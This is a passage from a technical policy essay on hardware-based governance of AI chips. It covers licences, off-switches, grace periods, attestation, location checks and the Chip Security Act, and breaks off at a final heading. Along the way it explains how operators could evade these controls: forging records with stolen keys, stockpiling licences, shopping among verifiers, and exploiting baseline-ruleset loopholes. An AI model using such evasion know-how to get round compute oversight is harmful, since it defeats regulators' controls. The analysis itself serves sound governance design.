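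Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The inspectors can start by asking for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They can then examine one facility more closely, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. If doubts remain, the parties can agree to more intrusive checks, up to letting outsiders read the developer's code.

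In extreme cases, the inspectors could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could be very expensive. A dishonest operator can also ignore the demand, which is the problem that the argument from silence started with. But inspectors would make the demand only as part of an investigation, so it would probably stop far fewer honest jobs than an automatic halt after every missed attestation.

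### When the threat of a penalty is enough

Logging does not prevent a violation directly. It works by making the violation a bad bet, which requires that

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation.

The chance of detection has to mean more than the chance that someone notices a gap. The reviewer must notice it, attribute it to a violation, and persuade somebody to impose the penalty. Suppose the violation is worth $200 million to the operator. The reviewer notices the gap 99% of the time, can show in 30% of those cases that it hid a violation, and gets the penalty imposed in half of the cases it can prove. The chance of punishment is

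0.99 × 0.30 × 0.50 = about 15%.

The penalty would have to exceed about $1.35 billion. A log that exposed every gap would lower this only to $1.33 billion. If the reviewer could prove a violation in 60% of cases instead of 30%, the penalty would fall to about $670 million. Power readings and inspections that help explain gaps may therefore do more for deterrence than further work on a log that already exposes gaps reliably.

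A regulator could also penalize the unexplained gap itself, so that the reviewer doesn't need to prove what happened during it. In this example, a penalty of about $400 million would be enough. But honest operators would sometimes pay for lost records and broken counters. The regulator could soften this with an allowance for ordinary faults and a charge that grows with the unexplained accelerator-hours beyond it. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply with some probability, to stop an operator from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one.

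The formula applies only if the operator fears punishment, so it does not work for the overt adversaries described earlier. Covert adversaries do want to stay hidden, but O'Gara and colleagues expect them to spend a lot on cheating, so the quality of the records is crucial. In the "minimally adversarial" setting that O'Gara and colleagues also describe, operators spend little on cheating and strongly want to avoid exposure, so logging is probably sufficient.

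Petrie and colleagues write that deterrence may not work on terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment or on powerful states that can resist it. They see the ability to constrain such actors as a main advantage of rules that the hardware enforces itself. A company could also be hard to deter if it expected a secret model to make it too important to punish, or if it was close to bankruptcy and had little to lose.

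A penalty can also satisfy the formula and still leave too much risk, since the formula compares the penalty with the operator's gain and ignores the harm to everyone else. If a violation might help someone build a biological weapon, even a few undeterred operators could be too many. O'Gara and colleagues mention the argument for preventive monitoring where the possible harm is so great that no later penalty would suffice. The same reasoning favors fail-closed controls for the most dangerous uses and logging for violations that a court can remedy.

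Petrie and colleagues note, however, that hardware enforcement lets whoever sets the rules easily exert great power over how people use the chips. A log gives the reviewer information but no ability to stop the chips that could be misused, so some operators and governments may accept logging when they would refuse a remote stop.

### What review cannot undo

For a model owner, late review is a poor substitute for withholding the key, because a reviewer who discovers that somebody copied the model's weights can't get them back. The thief may have made more copies, and can modify the model on hardware that produces no records. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own proposal, under which developers could train a model further on ordinary chips if its weights left the monitored chips unencrypted.

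*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) argues that signed, numbered receipts for a model's outputs can reveal a gap only after the information has left. It proposes a gate that checks each release of sensitive model information and blocks any that fail. The document is an individual's Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and is not a standard. Its distinction between recording a release and preventing one is still sound, and a cluster could apply it by letting computation continue during an outage while keeping weights and other sensitive data inside the protected system.

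This would be a sensible compromise for a model owner, who mainly fears that the weights will leave the cluster. It would do less for a regulator whose rule forbids the training itself. Even in that case, withholding the finished model until the verifier had appraised the stored evidence would deny the operator much of the benefit of the training, provided the operator couldn't bypass the restriction.

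Review also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a false history, and the hashes will match because the attacker calculated them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip's location, which someone with the key could fake from elsewhere. An attacker might also exploit an undiscovered flaw in approved firmware to make it produce false records, without learning the key.

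Baker and colleagues doubt that the present and next generations of AI chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, and cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. They also warn that manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws after production. In their example, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

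Failing closed does not solve this problem, because a compromised chip that can forge evidence will pass a live check as easily as a later one. Under either policy, the remedy is evidence from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues recommend combining on-chip records with separate network monitors, power sensors, interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technical checks that are not ready.

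Regular deposits can limit how much history an attacker can forge. If each chip sends the hash of its latest record to the regulator every hour, an attacker who steals the key on Friday can't rewrite Thursday's records without contradicting hashes the regulator already holds. During an outage the deposits stop, so the period open to forgery grows until the connection returns.

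## Grace periods, expiring licences and restricted modes

A relying party can also set a grace period, a fixed time for which an accelerator may keep running after its last successful attestation or licence has lapsed. The accelerator then runs through short failures, such as brief verifier outages, but stops if a failure lasts longer than the grace period. If the operator might be cheating, the chip itself has to enforce the limit, because an operator could switch off a timer in its own software.

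Most designs for this use an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or restricts itself. These designs are mainly intended for export controls and international agreements, so an issuer may approve a chip's use without checking its firmware. An issuer could also require the chip to pass attestation before each renewal, and the examples below assume that it does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI chips, describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, so how these designs would behave in a large cluster must mostly be inferred.

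### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The survey credits James Petrie with the most detailed design for a hardware off-switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has a usage allowance. To renew the allowance:

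1. The block generates a random nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the licence issuer.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.

The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation, so at any moment

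allowance = operations licensed since power-on − operations performed since power-on.

When the count reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. An operator can't reuse an old licence, because the block will be using a new nonce.

The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical attacks. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The main design stores no secret on the chip that an attacker could extract. However, a design flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and it would be hard to repair after manufacture because it would be repeated in thousands of blocks.

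Petrie also recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps days, for the operator to restore contact with the issuer if the connection fails. The operator could use a satellite link, for example, or have somebody carry a storage device to the issuer and back. Little data needs to be transferred, since Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip, or roughly 160 megabytes for 16,384 accelerators.

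### Restarting during an outage

Because the allowance returns to zero at power-on, a licence that lasts for days protects a chip from an issuer outage only if the chip stays on. A machine that loses power an hour into the outage loses the rest of its licence and can't run again until the issuer is back.

Large clusters restart machines often. A cluster of 2,048 eight-GPU servers would have about 4.7 interruptions a day at the rate reported for Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and about 13 at the rate of Meta's larger research cluster. If every interruption required a power cycle, the cluster would lose between 14 and 40 servers in a three-day outage. The real number would be lower, since operators can clear some faults without cutting the power. Spares could replace the lost servers, but only if the operator had switched them on and licensed them before the outage began. Keeping spares ready would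 use little of their allowance, because the allowance falls only when a block performs an operation.

A power cut at the whole site is worse because it resets every allowance at once and may take down the network connection. It could also make a licence sent by courier unusable, because the blocks would presumably generate new nonces at power-on and reject any licence issued for the old ones.

When power returns, every chip needs licences at once. In a calculation about nonces, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which averages about 23,000 licences a second. An issuer that could sign only at that rate would need more than an hour and a half to restart one cluster of 131,072 chips, even if it served no other chips.

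Giving each chip a small, fixed number of emergency starts would be safer than allowing an hour of unlicensed operation at every power-on, provided that each emergency start burned a microscopic fuse so that the chip couldn't use it again. With an unlicensed hour at every power-on, an operator could cut the power every hour and never need a licence.

Frequent restarts would also use up some of the alternative blocks that Petrie suggests in case the cryptography is broken. In one version, every licence reveals 50 bits of a 10,000-bit secret that the block shares with the issuer. Petrie allows for about 100 licences in five years, assuming that owners rarely reset the chips. A chip that restarted every week would need 200 licences in under four years, which could reveal the whole secret.

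### Stored licences and expiring rules

Petrie (2024) had earlier proposed a simpler system, offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. A manufacturer might add it to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, has an identifying number and permits a set number of clock cycles (10^15 in the paper's example). At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, that is about 6.8 days of continuous running. When the cycles run out, the chip checks its memory for another licence and halts if it finds none.

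This system can cope better with restarts, because a chip may store several licences in advance. A chip that powers off loses the rest of its current licence, but it can start the next one without contacting anybody. With four of the example licences, a chip that never restarts can run for 27 days, and one that restarts daily can run for four days.

The chip must keep a permanent record of which licences it has used. Petrie suggests burning spare fuses to do this, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last less than two years on a chip that restarts every week. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a variant in which the chip must get authorization from the regulator at every boot, so it can't restart during an outage.

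Stored licences also let an operator keep operating after a regulator stops issuing them. The real grace period is therefore the combined length of all stored licences. To limit stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its old licences before giving it new ones.

Both designs can also cancel an allowance early. In the 2024 version, the chip would discard the rest of its licence if its usage meters gave conflicting readings, and in the 2025 version a block could reset its allowance if it detected a voltage glitch. A faulty sensor would also trigger these defences against tampering, and during an outage the false halt could last until the issuer was available again.

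*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a protected security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS says some commercial hardware already uses such licences, but existing versions need much stronger protection before anyone relies on them against a determined attacker. O'Gara and colleagues also list resistance to tampering, potentially by states, as an open challenge for chip licensing.

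In flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), a sealed-enclosure design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, the rules expire unless the chip's owner renews them with firmware updates. Their *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) suggests that the monitoring processor block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests perhaps one month for the first versions, so that owners install bug fixes quickly, and longer periods once the firmware is stable. An onboard clock tracks the time, and the device locks down if the period ends without an update.

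| Design | What runs out | Period | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | An allowance of operations in each block | Days | The allowance returns to zero |
| Firmware-based offline licensing | An allowance of clock cycles | About a week in the example | The chip forfeits its current licence but can use a stored one |
| CNAS operating licence | A licence from the manufacturer or regulator | Renewed periodically | Depends on how the module stores the licence |
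| FlexHEG ruleset | The firmware that contains the rules | About three months, perhaps one at first | Presumably none, if the clock keeps running |

Three months may be reasonable for making operators adopt new rules, but it is a long time to go without checking a chip's firmware. The two periods don't have to match. A chip could run under a ruleset that lasts three months and also need a one-week licence, renewed after each successful attestation.

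### Choosing how long a licence lasts

A licence should outlast nearly all honest outages and expire before the operator can complete the violation that the regulator wants to prevent. If chips renew their licences on a regular schedule,

minimum time for repair = validity − renewal interval.

The longest that a chip can run after its last renewal is the full validity.

Suppose a chip renews at 09:00 every day and each licence is valid for seven days. If the verifier fails just before 09:00 on Tuesday, the chip still has Monday's licence, which expires at 09:00 the following Monday. That leaves six days for repair. If the verifier fails just after Tuesday's renewal, almost seven days remain.

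| Renewal | Validity | Minimum time for repair | Longest run after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1 day | 23 hours | 1 day |
| Daily | 7 days | 6 days | 7 days |
| Weekly | 30 days | 23 days | 30 days |
| Every 30 days | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |

Six days is much longer than the Google and Apple outages described earlier, which all ended within hours and would have been covered by a one-day licence with hourly renewal. The extra days allow for slower problems, such as a manufacturer taking most of a week to publish a missing reference value. The average length of past outages is a poor guide to how long a grace period should be, because the outages that exhaust one will tend to have unusual causes.

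The same licence would almost eliminate false halts from random errors, because a chip would have to fail six daily renewals in a row before its licence ran out. If each renewal failed independently with a probability of 1 in 100,000, that would practically never happen. Persistent faults would still stop the chip eventually, and a random error could stop it if it had just restarted and had no allowance.

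The longest acceptable licence or grace period depends on the rule being enforced. At the H100 rate used earlier, a cluster of 131,072 accelerators could exceed 10^25 operations in seven days, but not 10^26, so a regulator enforcing the lower limit would need licences that last about two days or less. No practical grace period is short enough to prevent the theft of a model's weights, so preventing theft requires the separate control on outgoing data described earlier.

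A grace period also helps an operator whose evidence shows tampering. If an employee loads altered firmware just after Monday's renewal, Tuesday's attestation fails and the issuer refuses to renew the licence, but the chip can run until the following Monday. The issuer can ask the operator to switch the machine off at once, but if the operator is dishonest, the issuer has to wait for the licence to expire. The issuer can have a policy of reserving the grace period for missing results, but it can't enforce that policy through the chip, which can run until its licence expires regardless of why no new one has arrived.

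Unused allowance must also not accumulate. In Petrie's off-switch, a new licence adds to the existing allowance. If the issuer granted seven days of operation every day, a chip that ran continuously would gain six spare days per day and hold about 180 days after a month. The block could prevent this by capping its allowance at seven days.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* identifies a similar problem with measuring a licence in clock cycles. An operator can leave a chip idle to save its licensed cycles for later, so a regulator might have to require usage reports. A licence that expires at a fixed time avoids this, but the chip then needs a secure clock. The licence also runs down while the cluster is idle, so an operator that shut down for a week of maintenance might return to find every licence expired.

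Frequent renewal is a burden for operators, especially at sites without an outside connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests delivering licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that no secrets can leave by the same route. This wouldn't be enough for Petrie's off-switch, because its nonces have to leave the site before a licence can come back. A site with only a one-way link would need licences that use a clock or serial number to prevent reuse.

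### Stopping in stages

The proposals concentrate on the final halt, but an operator can prepare for it. With a seven-day licence, the sequence might look like this:

| Time since the last renewal | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Alert the operator and the issuer, and keep retrying |
| 3 days | Start no new jobs, and try to get licences by another route |
| 2 hours before expiry | Save a checkpoint and stop the job |
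| 7 days | The chip halts |

The alert should identify the kind of failure and reach the issuer by a route that doesn't depend on the failed service. Otherwise the route could fail in the same outage, as Google's status page did.

The ban on new jobs stops the operator from committing to work that it may have to abandon. The ban must exempt restarts of jobs that were already running. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, so a scheduler that counted each restart as a new job would probably end such a run on the day the ban began. A dishonest operator might pass off a different job as a restart, so the scheduler would need a record of the original job to compare it with, such as a hash of its code and settings.

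A planned stop wastes much less computing time than a sudden one. With hourly checkpoints, a sudden halt of 16,384 accelerators loses about 8,200 accelerator-hours of work on average. An operator that saves a checkpoint just before stopping loses almost nothing except the time spent waiting for a licence.

Petrie's off-switch gives operators another reason to stop early. Its thousands of blocks perform different numbers of operations, so their allowances could run out at different times. Petrie notes that a chip with any broken part would produce faulty results. A chip might also produce them once some blocks have halted while others are still working. The operator would want to finish its last checkpoint well before then to avoid saving corrupted weights.

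A regulator doesn't need to trust the operator to carry out any of these early steps. If the operator ignores the alerts and keeps starting jobs, its chips still halt on the seventh day and it loses any unsaved work. The hardware has to enforce only the halt, and ordinary cluster software can handle the earlier steps.

If an issuer gives every cluster in a country licences that expire at the same moment, one long outage stops them all at once, and they all need new licences at once when it ends. Staggering the expiry dates would spread out both the halts and the recovery. Everyone else would also see that the problem was serious when the first small cluster stopped, while they still had time to act.

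Within one synchronous job, staggered expiry does more harm than good. Suppose the licences of 16,384 accelerators expire at times spread evenly over a day. The job stops when the first one expires, even though the remaining licences have half a day left on average. The issuer should give all the licences in a job the same expiry time, but let the chips renew at different times to avoid a burst of requests. A shared expiry time is easier to arrange with clocks than with operation counters, because chips that perform different numbers of operations use up their allowances at different rates.

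### Restricted modes

A chip without a current licence could enter a restricted mode that allows a reduced set of computations, instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues call the rules for such a mode a baseline ruleset, and compare it to a bill of rights because nobody could take the permitted uses away.

They suggest two kinds of permitted use. The first is any computation on a cluster too small to be very dangerous, or small enough that malicious actors could get as much unrestricted computing elsewhere. The chips would have to verify the cluster's size and its connection to the outside, since a small cluster with a fast enough link could secretly be part of a larger one. The second is specific work that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards or a common scientific simulation.

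Approving models in advance would be most useful for clusters that serve finished models. A hospital's diagnostic model could keep running through an outage of any length if the authorities had approved it. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the authorities approved most popular models, most chips used to run them might never need a licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. An outage would then stop far fewer chips.

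Mistakes in a baseline ruleset are hard to correct. The ruleset applies when a chip's other rules have expired, so an owner who finds a loophole in it can let the other rules expire, refuse all updates and keep using the loophole. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that security flaws in such a fallback could not be patched without the users' cooperation. The approvals are also irrevocable, even though a model may be found dangerous long after its release. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects baseline rulesets to be too technically challenging for early versions of flexHEG.

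Deciding how much to allow is also difficult, because a generous baseline leaves a regulator with little control and a very restrictive one is nearly a full shutdown. The main form of Petrie's off-switch avoids this choice because it is either on or off. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future research.

A large training job would gain little from either kind of permission. Suppose the baseline ruleset allowed clusters of up to 64 GPUs. An operator with 16,384 GPUs could divide them into 256 small clusters, but these could not exchange data fast enough to train one large model together. A run that took 60 days on the full cluster would take about 42 years on one of the small ones, if the model fitted at all. The authorities also can't approve a model in advance if the job is meant to create it.

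Slowing the chips might be better for training than limiting the size of the cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a fallback version that partially throttles the accelerator. A job running at a tenth of its normal speed would still make progress. But if only one chip's licence lapsed, the others would have to wait for it at every step, slowing the whole job to roughly a tenth of its normal speed. The operator would do better to replace that chip with a licensed spare.

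### One verifier or several

Extra verifiers can make an outage less likely in the first place. Their effect depends on how many of them have to approve a chip. Suppose there are three independent verifiers, each available 99.9% of the time. If any one of them is sufficient, the chip can't renew only when all three are down:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion.

If all three must agree, one failure is enough to prevent renewal:

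1 − 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = about 0.3%.

The stricter rule protects better against a corrupt or compromised verifier. The last column below assumes an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each verifier, again independently.

| Approval needed | Time unavailable per year | Chance that the attacker can approve a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.03 seconds | 3% |
| Any two of three | 95 seconds | 0.03% |
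| All three | 26 hours | 0.0001% |

On these assumptions, requiring two of three rather than any one reduces availability very little and makes a false approval about 100 times less likely. Petrie similarly suggests requiring signatures on licences from perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a licence.

The figure of one in a billion is far too optimistic because real outages are not independent. Besides the shared reference values and overloads described earlier, all three verifiers might run the same faulty software. If just 5% of each verifier's downtime came from causes that affected all three, they would be down together for about 26 minutes a year, roughly 50,000 times as long as if their failures were independent. Access to all three also depends on the cluster's own network connection. If that connection is available 99.9% of the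 time, the cluster will be cut off for almost nine hours a year, however many verifiers there are.

If approval from any one verifier is enough, an operator can also try several and present only a pass. For example, a chip with altered firmware might fail at two verifiers but pass at a third that has outdated reference values. To prevent this, the verifiers would have to share their refusals, or the relying party would have to ask all of them and let a clear finding of tampering override a pass.

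When the verifiers or issuers are governments, the same choice determines who can stop the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. If every state had to sign, any one of them could stop everybody's chips by refusing.

Under the proposal for flexHEG's rules, all the approving states would have to sign a new ruleset, but a majority of them, or even one, could extend the old ruleset if negotiations failed. This prevents a diplomatic deadlock from shutting down every chip on the same day. If one signature is enough, though, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring more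 signatures for an extension, having chips attest which ruleset they run, or keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. Each measure has drawbacks, and a chip smuggled to a secret site would not attest at all.

Petrie warns that chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys used to issue their licences, and recommends storing encrypted copies in several distant places. A grace period would only postpone the shutdown, although it would give the issuer a few days to recover a copy.

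For ordinary outages, a grace period makes it much less disruptive to require approval from all three verifiers. Under that rule, a chip may be unable to renew its licence for 26 hours a year, but with at least six days for repair, none of that time needs to stop a running job. Under Petrie's off-switch, machines that have just restarted need a licence immediately, so the grace period does not protect them. An issuer could therefore require all three verifiers for routine renewals but accept two for a restart, and limit the restart licence to one day.

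## Who may stop the chips: objections, bills and company policy

If chips stop when their licences run out, whoever issues the licences can stop a cluster by not renewing them. In a fail-closed system without licences, whoever runs the verifier has the same power. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this about their own flexHEG proposal, calling a licence required for all use of a chip "effectively a remote off-switch".

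A dishonest issuer can also refuse a licence and blame an outage, just as a dishonest operator can blame the network for a missing report. The cluster's owner sees only unanswered requests, but it could ask other sites whether they are getting licences. A long grace period would give it time to complain publicly or go to court before its chips stopped.

Petrie and colleagues distinguish the power to license chips from the power to set rules for them. A ruleset usually applies to every chip, so whoever writes it can't easily single out one company. A licence lets an authority act against one owner for something the chip can't observe, such as breaking a regulation. This is the main reason to have licences, but it also makes them easier to abuse than rulesets.

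Location checks can create the same power. In one version of flexHEG, a chip restricts itself unless it can show it is in a permitted place by exchanging signals with a trusted server, called a landmark. Whoever controls the landmarks decides which places are permitted. If the chip's requests identify it, a landmark can also shut down that one chip by not replying to it.

FlexHEG's enclosure can permanently disable a chip that someone has tampered with. Petrie and colleagues would separate that circuit from the rest of the system so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which means an issuer that went silent could halt a chip but not destroy it.

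### Limits on the issuer

Petrie and colleagues suggest making location requests anonymous, so that a landmark can't single out a chip to ignore. They acknowledge that the authority could refuse to answer any request that doesn't identify its sender. Anonymity would also give a large cluster little protection if all its requests came from one data center's network addresses, because the landmark could ignore the whole site. It is also a poor fit for attestation, since a verifier normally needs to identify a device to check whether the manufacturer has revoked its certificate.

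A chip could instead rely on landmarks run by several states, so that no single state could disable it by refusing to respond. But each extra landmark also adds a risk of false location readings. A state that wanted to help smugglers could secretly move its landmark close to the smuggled chips, making them appear to be in a permitted country.

For licences, the equivalent protection is to involve several governments. If a chip needs signatures from some of them,

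refusals needed to stop a chip = number of governments − signatures required + 1.

If a chip's license requires signatures from three of five governments, any three can license the chip by signing or stop it by refusing. If only two signatures are required, four governments would have to withhold their signatures to stop a chip, but two could collude to license one that the other three want stopped.

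Governments could also misuse their signatures on rule changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a state that secretly finds a way to break the rules on a very large number of chips. If it could then block changes to the rules by withholding its signature, it might be the only state not bound by them. Even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to other major states.

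The same document suggests that each chip could need a licence from the government of the country where its owner plans to use it. Foreign governments then couldn't stop the chip by refusing a licence. But this wouldn't help a company in a dispute with its own government, and a government that wanted to break an international agreement could license its own chips.

Petrie and colleagues also want authorities to be able to prove how they have used their licensing power. An authority can prove that it issued a licence by producing the licence. Proving that it did not issue one is harder, but other states might want that proof if a chip went missing. A cluster's owner would want to prove that it asked for a licence and got no answer. It could send each request through a public log that someone else runs, so that the authority couldn't later deny receiving the request.

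The surest way to limit the power to stop chips remotely is to give it to nobody. Petrie and colleagues say that chips set up only to verify claims would give states no new coercive power. Regulators would then depend on reports after the fact, which work only against operators who fear the consequences. Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which owners bind their own chips to rules for a fixed time and can prove they have done so. An owner who accepted a licence requirement this way would still depend on whoever issues the licence, but only until the commitment ended.

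### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In 2025 NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued against any built-in control that could remotely disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA calls such a control a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It also says a switch wired into a chip is a permanent flaw outside the user's control and would damage trust in American technology. NVIDIA's GPUs run in CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, where a wrongful shutdown could endanger people.

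The use of GPUs in scanners and radar is a good argument against putting a remote stop in every GPU, but a weak one against a rule for large training clusters. The licences that CNAS proposes, for example, would apply only to high-performance data-center chips. Wrongly halting a training run wastes its owner's time and money but seldom endangers anybody. But the same data-center GPUs might train a model one month and analyze scans for a hospital the next, so a rule limited to data-center chips could still harm patients unless it exempted that kind of work.

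Any remote stop has a single point of failure, even one that applies only to training clusters, but how serious this is depends on the design. If chips obeyed a stop command, an attacker who could forge it might halt all of them within seconds. Expiring licences need no stop command. An attacker who stole the issuer's signing key could run chips without permission, but couldn't use it to cancel existing licences. To stop licensed chips, the attacker would have to keep the issuer offline until their licences expired.

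Long licences and several independent issuers therefore resolve much of this objection, though they delay a stop that the authorities have good reason to want. They don't help if the flaw is in the chip's own stopping circuit. NVIDIA's point about permanence applies strongly to Petrie's embedded off-switch, because its security blocks would be hard to repair.

NVIDIA accepts some remote dependencies. Its own architecture for confidential models needs remote services to start a job, but customers choose to use that architecture. NVIDIA makes the same distinction for smartphones, where it considers "find my phone" and remote wiping acceptable because they are optional and the user controls them.

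NVIDIA's principle suits a model owner protecting its own weights, but a regulator gains little from a stop that the operator can switch off. The principle therefore rules out fail-closed checks on unwilling operators, however well designed.

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' communications. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill of that name, replies that software for checking a chip's location would need no new hardware and couldn't read the user's data. This is a good defense of location checks, but the Fund says it opposes kill switches too, so it doesn't answer NVIDIA's main argument. An operating licence wouldn't have to expose users' data either, but like Clipper it would rely on a few central keys that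 everyone has to trust.

### China's questions about backdoors

NVIDIA has reason to worry about trust. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company over whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA firmly denies it. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (September 2025), the company issued its statement against kill switches in response to Chinese authorities' questions about the security of its chips.

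Transformer points out that location checks require neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. A foreign buyer may still reasonably wonder whether a later firmware update would add one. With an American operating licence, that worry would be justified, because the issuer could stop the chips. Transformer also describes the commercial risk that foreign customers turn to suppliers such as Huawei, although it judged Huawei's chips to be far behind in quality and scale.

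### How a location check can fail

The best-known method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a landmark. The chip signs its answer with its own key, as in attestation. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the answer takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. If congestion stretches this to 20 milliseconds, the timing shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometers, a range that may include a forbidden country. An operator can delay an answer but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. Since congestion can also slow the answer from a chip that hasn't moved, a slow answer is not evidence of a move.

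A fail-closed location rule could stop chips because of a busy network. The location checks that supporters of the Chip Security Act envision would be fail-open. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that a chip would keep working exactly as before, even if someone had moved it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten House version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Representative Bill Huizenga then offered the measure as an addition to the annual defense bill, in a text dated 28 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The two texts differ considerably:

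| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Location verification, within 180 days | A mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, within one year |
| Reports to the government | Export licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The Commerce Department's final rule may require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
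| Further measures | Commerce must study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function, and must require any added mechanism it finds appropriate | Commerce must study improvements, with no mention of modifying chips, and may require those it finds appropriate |
| Kill switches | No clause | A clause on how to read the section |

The item about modifying chips alarmed critics of the original bill. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law interpreted it as covering reduced performance or a kill switch.

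The June text answers them with a rule of construction, which tells courts and officials how to read the law. Nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (The Secretary is the Secretary of Commerce, and geofencing means restricting a chip to certain places.)

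This clause is narrower than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. On its plain wording, the section doesn't require Commerce to mandate a kill switch. The clause doesn't bar Commerce from requiring one under its other powers, or a chipmaker from building one voluntarily. Because it covers only "this section", it also wouldn't prevent Congress from passing a separate licensing law.

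The reporting rule would come close to a legal version of fail-open with logging, because the chip would keep running while the failure was checked and reported. A failure to confirm that the chip is where it should be would trigger the rule, so a missing answer could count as well as a bad one. Commerce would have to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report was due, which should filter out most network faults. Violators would face penalties under existing export-control law.

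Huizenga's text also accepts on-site audits and periodic "attestations" that all the chips are accounted for, so chips would not always have to respond to a remote server. These attestations are a company's own statements, not signed evidence from a device. A company headquartered in the United States could use this route only if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. This would suit sites with no outside connection, but a monthly audit would provide little evidence of where a chip was between visits.

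The measure would not cover most of the clusters an AI regulator might care about. Under its rule of construction, nothing in the section directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States, or to chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centers. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

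### Progress in Congress

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October 2026. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

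On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Act and two related measures in the final bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the measures needed. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the measures had changed very little and that Congress might release the text within days. As of 4 December the Act was therefore likely to become law but had not passed, and the wording of its kill-switch clause could still differ from the June text.

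### Foster's proposal for licensed chips

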